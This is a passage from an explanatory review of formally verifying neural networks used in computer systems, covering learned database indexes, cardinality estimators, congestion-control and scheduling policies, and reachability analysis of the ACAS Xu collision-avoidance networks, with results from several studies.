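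An early benchmark for VNN-COMP merged all the models into one large network, with extra neurons to imitate the selection. He and colleagues report that the artificial weights of these neurons made verification numerically unstable, so they trained a single network in place of the separate models. This network, with four or six layers and 128 neurons in each hidden layer, became the competition's learned index.

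The replacement is much harder to train and would make a poor index. Even the smaller version has about 33,000 parameters, so one prediction takes about 33,000 multiplications, while a binary search over 150,000 keys takes 18 comparisons. The competition results on these networks provide some information about verifiers but little about whether a practical learned index is safe.

### Retraining with counterexamples

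Counterexample-guided training is a way to improve a network that a verifier has rejected. The developer adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, retrains the network and verifies it again, repeating these steps until the network passes or time runs out. Unlike certified training, this method uses only the verifier's output, so it works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

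Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021), in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*, built such a loop, called Ouroboros, and tried it on a two-stage index. They avoided the selection problem by verifying the stages separately. The first model had to choose either the correct second-stage model or one next to it. Each second-stage model had to be accurate on its own part of the keys and on any keys from neighbouring parts that the first model might wrongly send to it. When the verifier found a counterexample, usually an absent key, Ouroboros added the key to the training data, along with the position it would have if inserted.

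The file held 190,000 different whole numbers, drawn evenly at random from 0 to 1 million. The first model had two layers of 16 neurons, and the ten second-stage models were linear, with about 19,000 specifications each. Tan and colleagues began with ε = 100 and raised it by 50 whenever a model had failed after five retrainings. The first model passed immediately. The second-stage models did as follows:

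| Second-stage models | Retrainings of each | Final ε |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 150 |
| 1 | 13 | 200 |

On a laptop, verification took 4 seconds for the first model and 7 seconds for the other ten together. A different verifier took 18 and 155 seconds, respectively. Relaxing the bound would add little work for the database, because even ε = 200 leaves 401 cells, which binary search can handle in 9 comparisons.

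These results are weak evidence that retraining on counterexamples helps. No model that failed the first check met the original bound, and three of the four passed on the first retraining after Tan and colleagues relaxed it. This is not surprising for linear models, because a straight line through 19,000 randomly scattered keys misses some by dozens of positions however well it fits, and a few extra training points barely move it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may never succeed, for instance if the specification is too strict.

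Here too, running the index on every possible key would have settled the question without a verifier, because the keys were whole numbers up to 1 million. That is not feasible for 64-bit keys, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

A later version of the system had more success. In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) report verified networks for five applications. They also made training account for the specification, which sped up the loop by a factor of 2.8 on average.

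### Cardinality estimation and monotonicity

Before a database runs a complicated query, it chooses the order in which to combine the tables based on how many rows it expects at each step. A bad estimate can make the query very slow, but the query still returns the correct rows. An error in a learned index can be more serious, because it may cause the database to miss rows.

He and colleagues derive several specifications from the logic of queries. The estimate must not be negative or exceed the size of the table, and adding a condition to a query must not raise it. If n rows have a year before 2015 and m rows have a year before 2020, the estimate for any cut-off between those years must lie between n and m. The estimator must also be monotonic, so a wider query never gets a smaller estimate. For example, the estimate for "year before 2020" must be at least as high as the one for "year before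 2015".

Monotonicity compares two outputs of the same network, but the competition's original specification language, VNN-LIB 1.0, could only describe a single run. He and colleagues therefore combined two copies of the network into one that outputs the difference between their estimates. The first copy receives the narrower query and the second the wider one, and the verifier proves that the first estimate minus the second is never positive. This doubles the number of inputs from 154 to 308, but most stay fixed because they encode choices such as which tables to use, and fewer than ten of the original network's inputs can vary. The proof is hardest where the two queries are almost the same, because the true difference between the estimates is close to zero and even a slightly loose bound can make the proof fail.

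VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express such a comparison directly. Ladner and colleagues explain that it allows specifications with several networks or several runs of one network, and that it adds nonlinear operations and a formal grammar. Developers no longer need to build the doubled network by hand, but the verifier still has to bound both runs together. In the 2026 competition, every regular benchmark had a version in the new language, though some tools fell back on the old language when they encountered constructs they didn't support.

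When He and colleagues checked tens of thousands of specifications on estimators with hidden layers of 128 or 2,048 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved at most half in any group, with a higher share for monotonicity than for the other properties. An estimator can evidently be useful on average and still break basic rules of counting.

### Learned Bloom filters

An ordinary Bloom filter is a compact table used to test whether an item belongs to a set. It sometimes returns yes for an item outside the set but never returns no for one inside it, so a database can skip a slow disk search whenever the result is no. A neural network used in its place can take up less memory, but it may return no for an item that is in the set.

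Kraska and colleagues prevented false negatives without verifying the network. They put every member that the network misses into a small ordinary Bloom filter, which checks each item the network rejects. The combined system therefore never rejects a member, however inaccurate the network is. If the network is poor, the second filter grows and the memory savings disappear.

A verifier can still help bound how often the network is wrong. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues) uses a network whose two inputs are latitude and longitude. It divides the map into 10,000 equal cells, verifies each one and calculates the share that pass. This share is a cautious estimate of how much of the map the network gets right, because a single bad point makes a whole cell fail. But it measures area, so if most queries come from a few cities, the error rate in use could be much higher or lower than the share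 of failed cells.

### Six applications in NN4SysBench

NN4SysBench is a collection of verification problems from computer systems. Besides the three database uses, it includes congestion control for internet traffic (a network called Aurora), video streaming (Pensieve) and job scheduling (Decima). The collection has an original version of each network and a simplified one that current tools can read. Lin and colleagues generated ten specifications for each combination of network and type of requirement, with a limit of 180 seconds each. The project's website, NN4SysBench, lists these results for α,β-CROWN on the simplified networks:

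| Application | Specifications | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | 60 | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| Cardinality estimation | 40 | 29 | 0 | 11 |
| Learned Bloom filter | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Congestion control (two of three networks) | 100 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Video streaming | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Job scheduling | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For cardinality estimation, α,β-CROWN proved all 20 specifications for the estimators with about 100,000 parameters, but only 9 of 20 for those with 25 million. The developers had trained the new index and cardinality networks in a loop with a verifier, so the improvement over the 2022 results doesn't necessarily mean that the verifier got better.

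The other tool in the comparison, the SMT-based verifier Marabou, was often faster on small networks, even though it ran without a GPU. It took 0.6 seconds instead of 3.1 for the easiest index problems. It couldn't read any of the cardinality networks because they contain operations it doesn't support.

Lin and colleagues caution that a counterexample does not prove that the original system is unsafe, because they retrained the networks themselves. They also describe many of their specifications as desirable rather than compulsory.

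### Who writes the specifications?

A short program can generate every specification for a learned index from the sorted file. Other specifications depend on human judgement, and people make mistakes even in simple cases. A paper by He and colleagues correctly explains that the query for years before 2015 can't return more rows than the query for years before 2020, but it prints the inequality between the two estimates the wrong way round. A verifier given that formula would try to prove the opposite requirement.

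*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates specifications from measured data. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by whether some input is above or below a threshold, so each final branch corresponds to a box of inputs. For a numerical output, the specification requires the network's prediction to stay within one standard deviation of the average output measured in that box.

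They tested the method on four tasks, none of them from databases. One was to predict a mobile network's throughput from four earlier measurements, for which they also had human-written specifications. In the results below, precision is the share of covered measurements that satisfy the specifications, recall reflects how much of the data the specifications cover, and F1 combines the two.

| Source of specifications | Precision | Recall | F1 |
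|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.62% | 38.86% | 54.22% |
| Regular grid | 77.60% | 99.48% | 87.19% |
| AutoSpec | 71.89% | 99.97% | 83.63% |

AutoSpec covered far more cases than people did, but a simple grid did better overall. More importantly, about 28% of the real measurements that AutoSpec covered violated its specifications, so a network that predicted every measurement perfectly would fail verification. AutoSpec did much better on an intrusion-detection task with 78 inputs, where its precision reached 99.96% and the grid was too slow to finish. Its precision fell to 43.22% on a task with 4,096 inputs that involved directing radio beams.

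Jin and colleagues also give each specification a statistical guarantee. With N independent samples, its true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), except with probability δ. For 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 0.55 percentage points. This accuracy counts every sample outside the specification's box as a success, so a specification whose box contains 1% of the data would score at least 99% even if every measurement inside the box broke the rule. This helps explain how all of AutoSpec's specifications for the radio-beam task could meet their guarantees despite their low precision. The formula also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone drew the samples, but Jin and colleagues use the same data to create the specifications and measure their accuracy.

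A second approach derives the specification from the older algorithm that the network is meant to replace. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to video streaming and congestion control. Its tool, SpecTRA, records the decisions of two established algorithms and looks for regions of the input space where neither makes certain choices. It groups neighbouring regions into boxes, and the specification forbids the network from making those choices inside them.

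These specifications covered 96% of the situations in test data from one established streaming algorithm, compared with 1% for an earlier handwritten set. For BBR, a congestion-control algorithm, coverage was 74%, again compared with 1%. But BBR violated the generated specifications in 19% of the situations they covered, and Chaudhary and colleagues treat them as guidance rather than strict requirements. They also found that the streaming and congestion-control specifications from the 2023 verification competition covered none of the situations recorded from the established algorithms.

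## Can neural networks that control internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling be verified?

When a neural network manages internet traffic or a computing cluster, each of its decisions affects what it observes next. If a sender transmits faster, for example, queues build up along the route and the next delay measurements are higher. A learned database index has no such feedback, since its answer to one query doesn't affect which key comes next. Checking each decision separately is therefore not enough for these controllers. One that lowers its sending rate slightly at every step may never break a single-step limit but still end up sending almost nothing.

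### The learned policies

A policy is a rule that turns recent measurements into an action. Developers train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Much of the research concerns five policies:

| Policy | What it decides | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Whether an internet sender raises, keeps or lowers its rate | 48 |
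| Orca | How far to scale the sending limit that a conventional algorithm suggests | 512 |
| Pensieve | The quality at which to download the next few seconds of a video | 384 |
| DeepRM | Which waiting job a computing cluster starts next, if any | 20 |
| Decima | Which part of which job a data-processing cluster runs next | 48 |

The networks can be this small because experts have chosen a few informative inputs for them. Aurora has 30 inputs, which are three statistics for each of its last ten rate changes. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest one so far, the latency gradient shows whether the delay is rising, and the sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived. Because these statistics have clear meanings, a person can define "excellent network conditions" by giving a range for each input, whereas nobody can define what an image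 shows by giving a range for each pixel.

### Unrolling a policy over several steps

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presented whiRL, a tool that checks sequences of decisions. The user supplies the policy, the possible states, the states where a run can start, a rule for which states can follow a given state, and a requirement. A state in whiRL is the policy's input, so it contains only what the policy can observe.

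Under the rule for Aurora, the next state keeps the nine most recent entries of the history and adds a new one. The new measurements can take any value the user allows, so they represent the internet's reaction without a model of how the internet works.

The tool then makes k copies of the network, connects their inputs through this rule and passes the result to the verifier Marabou, which searches for a run that breaks the requirement. This technique is called bounded model checking. For a safety requirement (something bad never happens), Marabou looks for a run that reaches a bad state. For a liveness requirement (something good eventually happens), it looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good state, since such a run could repeat forever.

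If the search finds no violation, a longer run might still break the requirement, and increasing k soon requires much more computation. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and k copies of it have 2ᵏⁿ. Eight copies of Aurora have 384 neurons.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduced whiRL 2.0, which uses k-induction to extend the tool to runs of any length. To prove a liveness requirement, it searches for k consecutive states, starting from any state, that include no good state. If no such sequence exists, every run must reach a good state at least once in every k steps.

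Suppose a sender records its last two delays, p and then q, and raises its rate whenever p − q + 0.1 is positive. Delays can take any value from 0 to 0.25. The sender doesn't raise its rate if the delay has just risen by at least 0.1. This can happen twice in a row, with delays of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but a third time would need a delay of at least 0.3. The sender therefore raises its rate at least once in every three decisions. The proof works because consecutive states share a measurement: each q becomes the next p. If the verifier treated the states as unrelated, it could set p = 0 and q = 0.1 every time, and the proof would fail.

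For a safety requirement, the tool checks the first few steps from the permitted starting states, then tries to prove by induction that no sequence of k steps from any state ends in a bad one. If the induction fails, the counterexample may begin in a state that no real run can reach, so the result is inconclusive and the tool tries a larger k.

Another way to cover all steps is to find an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad state, and that no transition leads out of. No algorithm can find useful invariants for every system. In whiRL 2.0, the user chooses which quantity to limit, and the tool narrows down the limit by binary search, calling the verifier for each value it tries.

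### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues had to change the policies before checking them. Marabou did not support Aurora's smooth activation functions, so they replaced these with ReLU and retrained the network, which earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM normally output a probability for each action, and the researchers made them always take the most probable one. Some of the original systems have conventional rules that override the network, so a violation found in a changed policy might not occur in the complete system.

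For Aurora, "excellent conditions" means that all ten entries show a delay within 1% of the minimum, hardly any change in delay, and no lost packets. "Heavy loss" means the same low delay but at least twice as many packets sent as received. Low delay and heavy loss can occur together on a link whose buffers are too small for a queue to form.

| Policy | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: do not keep the same rate for ever | No violation up to k = 10 |
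| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate immediately | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | No violation up to k = 8 |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: do not stay at the lowest quality | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually choose the lowest quality | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |

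The counterexample in the second row shows a serious fault. Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate on an uncongested link until it reaches the minimum, and stays there.

The first three Aurora checks took seconds. The fourth took seconds for k up to 3 and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9, it had not finished after 24 hours. Pensieve's checks took between a few seconds and about an hour. They covered videos of three to nine four-second pieces (12 to 36 seconds), whereas a two-hour film has 1,800 such pieces.

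Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve's results stem from its reward, which penalises interrupted playback heavily and offers less incentive to use spare bandwidth. More training didn't seem to help. When they checked Aurora and Pensieve during training, the requirements that the finished networks met already held early on. The requirements that the finished Aurora network failed had never held.

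DeepRM had four safety requirements. It should start a small job when half the cluster is free, and a single large job when the whole cluster is free. The other two require it to wait when the cluster is full, one with five small jobs in the queue and the other with five large ones. whiRL refuted three of the requirements and proved one, each within seconds. The paper is inconsistent about which one whiRL proved, because it gives the number of the first requirement but describes the second.

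Later work by Amir and colleagues supports the earlier work. They let the cluster's utilisation range from 0 to 100% and proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, small or large, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, so it never waits, even if the cluster is full. This proof is more informative than the original counterexamples, which could have been rare exceptions.

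### Proofs for runs of any length

Amir and colleagues report two proofs about Aurora that hold for infinite runs. The proof that the policy eventually raises its sending rate in excellent conditions took a few seconds with k = 2. The proof that it eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss took about 4.5 hours with k = 5.

The first proof and the earlier counterexample cannot both hold for the same network with the same limits, because any two consecutive states without a rate increase would make the induction fail at k = 2. Amir and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have used a separately trained network.

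Even if the proof is correct, it guarantees less than it seems to. A sender that alternately raised its rate by 1% and cut it by 10% would satisfy the requirement, although its rate would fall by about 9% every two steps. A limit on the size of the cuts would help, and whiRL 2.0 can find such a limit in seconds by searching for the largest cut Aurora could make in excellent conditions.

Amir and colleagues ran a similar search for the loss levels at which Aurora fails to slow down. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until the copies earned about the same reward. Unexpectedly, failures depended on how much the sending ratio had varied within the recorded history in some copies, and on its absolute level in others. The rewards did not reveal that these policies would behave differently outside their training conditions.

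The proof for Pensieve is narrow. It took about 20 minutes with k = 1 and covers any number of remaining pieces of video, but it assumes that all eight recorded downloads took the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, and that the viewer has four seconds of video in reserve. It also shows only that Pensieve's most likely choice is not the highest of six qualities, whereas the earlier requirement was that Pensieve eventually choose the lowest.

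Decima is harder to encode because it represents each job as a graph of dependent stages. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) verifies strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot gain an advantage by misdescribing their jobs, for both single decisions and sequences of decisions. Both versions of the property apply only to variations on particular sets of jobs, much as local robustness applies only to particular images. Extending the proof to all sets of jobs below a certain size would require checking each set separately, which the paper leaves to future work.

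### Putting the verifier into Orca's training

Orca works together with TCP Cubic, a widely used conventional algorithm. Cubic sets the congestion window, the amount of data that can be in transit before the receiver acknowledges it. At regular intervals, Orca's network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the sender uses

window = 2²ᵃ × the window suggested by Cubic.

The network can therefore multiply the window by any factor from a quarter to four. This limits a single decision, but repeated cuts can still keep a connection slow. In one test on a link with spare capacity, Cubic calculated windows of more than 100 packets, and Orca kept reducing them to below 50.

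In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained Orca with a verifier in the loop. They later renamed their system Canopy. Their first requirement is that the window must not grow if all recent queuing delays are in the top quarter of the normalised range, and must not shrink if they are all in the bottom quarter. The second is a robustness requirement that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%. The researchers trained a separate controller for each requirement.

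At every training step, the verifier replaces the delay measurements with intervals, keeps the other inputs at their current values and computes a range for the resulting window. The controller's reward is the share of that range that meets the requirement. Suppose the delay is low, the previous window was 110 packets and Cubic now outputs 100. If the bounds on a are −0.1 and 0.2, the new window lies between 87 and 132 packets, a change of between −23 and +22. Only changes from 0 to +22 meet the requirement, so the reward is about 0.49.

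The total reward is a weighted average of Orca's original reward (75%), which favours high throughput and low delay, and the verifier's reward (25%). This resembles the mixed losses used to train image classifiers. The verifier's reward is zero whenever the whole range is forbidden, whether it misses the permitted region by one packet or by a hundred, so it gives no direction for improvement in the worst cases.

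Yang and colleagues tightened the bounds by splitting the delay range into five slices during training and 50 during evaluation. Even five slices slowed training from 29.6 to 6.2 epochs (training rounds) per second. They tested the 2024 controllers on 22 emulated links, 18 with artificial changes in bandwidth and four based on real recordings, and recomputed the bounds at every time step. The table gives the average share of slices for which the verifier proved the requirement.

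| Requirement | Orca | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| High delay: the window does not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| Low delay: the window does not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% |

The training also improved measured performance. The 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large buffers. The trade-off was 7.5% lower bandwidth use on highly variable links with large buffers. When the researchers added random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, bandwidth use fell by as much as 18% for Orca but by at most 2% for the controller trained for robustness.

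Each certificate covers a range of delays at one moment, with every other measurement fixed at its current value. This is much narrower than a proof that the controller always meets the requirement. For the high-delay requirement, the verifier proved all 50 slices at only 50–66% of time steps, though the controller may still meet the requirement in the unproved slices.

### No trustworthy model of the internet

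A controller proven to meet both delay requirements could still provide an unusable connection. For example, a controller that always kept its window at one packet would meet them, because its window would never grow or shrink, but it would transfer hardly any data.

Proving a minimum throughput requires a model of how the internet connection responds to each sending rate. Physics provides approximate equations of motion for a drone, but a connection's response depends on the route, the buffers along it, the number of other senders and the algorithms they use. The sender can't observe most of these, and any of them can change during the connection.

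Eliyahu and colleagues note that training emulators miss many details of real networks, and that even a policy trained on live traffic can encounter new conditions when a route changes or other traffic appears. Yang and colleagues exclude requirements about sequences of decisions from their method because these would need a model of the environment, and such models generally involve strong assumptions.

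whiRL avoids the problem by letting the next measurement be almost anything. Its proofs therefore hold however the internet reacts, as long as the conditions in the requirement persist. But whether excellent conditions persist after a sender raises its rate is exactly what a model of the network would have to predict. The freedom also means that some counterexamples may depend on reactions that no real network would produce.

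Job scheduling is easier in this respect because starting a job reduces the free processors and memory by known amounts, which a verifier can track exactly. The main uncertainty is which jobs arrive next and whether they take as long as expected.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Another approach is to try to detect the network's errors while the system is running. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and switch to a conventional method when it exceeds a threshold. They argue that verification works only for small models and requires formal specifications that developers struggle to write, whereas their approach needs no specification. They tested it on three tasks.

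The first task was to predict how much memory bandwidth a planned Google server would need. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on four server types from their training data, but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. The researchers also trained a Bayesian neural network, which outputs a distribution instead of a single number, and used the spread of that distribution to measure uncertainty. Its error was 8.7% on the familiar servers and 47.7% on Amber, while the spread rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second. An engineer who saw the larger spread could reject the Amber prediction and run a slow simulation instead.

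A high spread didn't simply mean that a server was new. When the researchers trained the network on only two server types, its errors on two unseen types were about 12%, with spreads of 1.9 and 3.4. This is encouraging, but the predictions failed badly only on Amber, so the test provides little evidence of how reliably the method would catch other failures.

The second task was to allocate processors to a social-network application on a seven-machine cluster. An existing learned manager, Sinan, kept the application within its response-time limits almost all the time for up to 150 users, the highest load in its training data. Violations rose to 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. Gohil and colleagues added conformal prediction, which uses errors on separate data to put an interval around each prediction. When the interval was too wide, the system switched to a simple rule, adding processors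 when utilisation was high and removing them when it was low. This reduced violations by 2–11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4–16%, but it would have had to replace Sinan's model.

The third task allowed only microseconds for each decision. Heimdall, a small network, predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond slowly to a request and, if so, sends the request to another drive. A Bayesian network took 238 microseconds per prediction, which was far too long. The researchers instead measured how far each request's inputs were from the average training input, which took about 7 microseconds. If the distance was too large, the system sent the request to both drives and used the first answer. The system treated only about 5% of requests as uncertain, and this method cut the average delay by 12% and the 99.9th-percentile delay by 56%.

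Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that their framework limits the harm caused by wrong predictions but doesn't prevent them. It cannot detect when a network is confidently wrong. The statistical guarantee of standard conformal prediction assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, which is no longer true when the load rises far beyond the training range. The fallback also has to be good enough for the conditions in which it takes over. For example, adding processors by a fixed rule may be too slow for a sudden surge in users.

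Runtime checks can also use specifications. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues proposed guardrails for operating systems, in which a developer specifies a property and the action to take when the system violates it. Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure already use SOL, a framework that checks whether a learned model has been accurate and can revert to a safe default. Gohil and colleagues suggest adding their uncertainty estimates to SOL so that it can reject an uncertain prediction before acting on it.

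## Can a verifier follow a neural controller over time?

Engineers have fairly good equations for how an aircraft or a car moves, but not for how an internet connection behaves. A verifier can combine these equations of motion with a neural controller and calculate, step by step, where the machine could go. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

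### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu's developers first stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects the network based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

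Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used their SMT-based verifier to check ten properties of these networks, including the following:

| Property | Networks | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours per proof |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 39 minutes per refutation |
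| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 8 minutes |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The slowest proof took 50 hours, while the best tools in the 2026 competition took less than two minutes for each check on these networks.

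Some of the ten properties are false. The 35 refutations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The refutation in the last row exposed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

### Why correct advisories can still lead to a collision

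Even if all ten properties were true, two aircraft could collide. The properties cover only parts of the input space, and each concerns a single run of a network. When the intruder is directly ahead, for example, the network must not output "clear of conflict". A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft's heading would never change by more than 1.5 degrees. A turn can also come too late, or a later advisory can cancel it.

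*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee must account for the aircraft's motion. Its two open-source examples, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, imitate early versions of the real systems, some of which were not publicly available.

### Computing reachable sets

The reachable set at time t contains every state that the closed loop can be in after t steps from a given set of starts. For a closed loop

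x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))),

the exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. It begins with R(0), the set of starts. At each step, it finds an enclosure R(t+1) that contains f(x, π(x)) for every x in R(t). If none of the enclosures overlaps the unsafe set, the closed loop is safe for the whole period. To prove that the machine reaches a goal at a certain time, the enclosure for that time must lie entirely inside the goal.

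If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the machine never reaches. The verifier then needs tighter enclosures or one actual run that ends in an unsafe state.

Most machines move continuously, while the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. A proof should therefore also enclose the motion between readings. Otherwise, a drone could fly through a thin wall between two readings without the verifier detecting it.

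A proof over five seconds covers every starting state in R(0), but it doesn't rule out a crash in the sixth second or apply to a starting state just outside R(0). Proofs without a time limit usually use a different method, such as finding a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory.

### Why enclosures grow

Suppose a plant rotates its two state variables by 45° around the origin at every step. The possible starting states form a square from −1 to 1 in both variables. After one step, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it extends from −1.41 to 1.41. The verifier then rotates this entire box, including the corners that no real trajectory reaches, and encloses the result in a box from −2 to 2. Each step multiplies the box's width by √2. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide,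 and after 24 steps it is 4,096 times as wide.

The enclosure grows for a different reason when the verifier treats the controller and the plant separately. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller outputs u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, although its true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the enclosure extends to about 58 in each direction, which makes the controller look unstable even though the real state is within 0.001 of zero.

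### Tighter enclosures

One remedy is to use shapes other than boxes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, with every aᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and g₁ to gₘ are fixed vectors. The square in the example has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate a zonotope, the verifier only has to rotate its centre and vectors, which is exact, so after eight steps it gets the original square back.

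Zonotopes also preserve the connection between controller and plant, because both can use the same coefficients. In the halving example, x = a and u = −0.5a, so their sum is 0.5a, which is correct.

ReLU functions and sines are not linear, so the verifier has to approximate them and add a new vector to cover the error. The number of vectors grows with every step until the verifier has to merge some, which makes the set even larger. Zonotopes also fit curved sets poorly because they have flat sides. Polynomial zonotopes, which can multiply coefficients together, can follow curves more closely.

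A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains all the errors so far. The polynomial keeps track of how the variables depend on each other, and the enclosure stays tight as long as the interval stays small.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that combine these ideas in different ways. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, inserts CROWN's linear bounds on the controller into a Taylor model of the plant. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow further linear constraints on the coefficients. Star sets let a verifier compute the exact reachable set for a ReLU controller and a linear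 plant, but this takes a lot of computation when the set of starting states is large.

Splitting the set of starting states also helps. If the verifier cuts the rotating square into 10 × 10 smaller squares and follows each with its own boxes, the boxes together are 2.5 times as wide as the real square after eight steps, instead of 16 times. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Cutting each variable into ten parts produces 100 pieces for two variables and a trillion for twelve.

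### ACAS Xu in closed loop

ACAS Xu is harder to follow over time than most controllers because it switches between networks. If an enclosure contains states that produce different advisories, the verifier has to follow each advisory separately, and each branch can split again a second later. Researchers have applied NNV and a related tool, nnenum, to the closed loop, but only for specific scenarios with small sets of initial states.

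In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover the system's entire operating range. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. In their model, a collision occurs when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

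They worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the network would have issued the required advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, a distance at which the system is inactive. With a fixed advisory, the motion over one second is linear in their variables, so they could calculate the earlier states exactly and avoid the growth described above.

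Bak and Tran avoided bounding the networks by rounding the state before passing it to them. They first used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so it is enough to run the network on the relevant ones, whatever its size or design. The proof applies to the system with rounding, but any collision the method finds can be replayed on the original system.

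The attempted proof involved 1,267,200 groups of collision states. Finding a collision that also happened without rounding usually took less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but still collided with it. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°, which are very different numbers for the same direction, and the advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision.

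Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. The proof has a gap because it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

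Random simulation found far fewer kinds of failure than the backward search. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the altitude difference was changing, a batch of 1.5 million encounters usually contained no collisions.

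Rounding also saves a lot of computation. An earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, with smaller networks and both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute, using at most about two processor-hours. However, the forward method can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots.

### The ARCH competition

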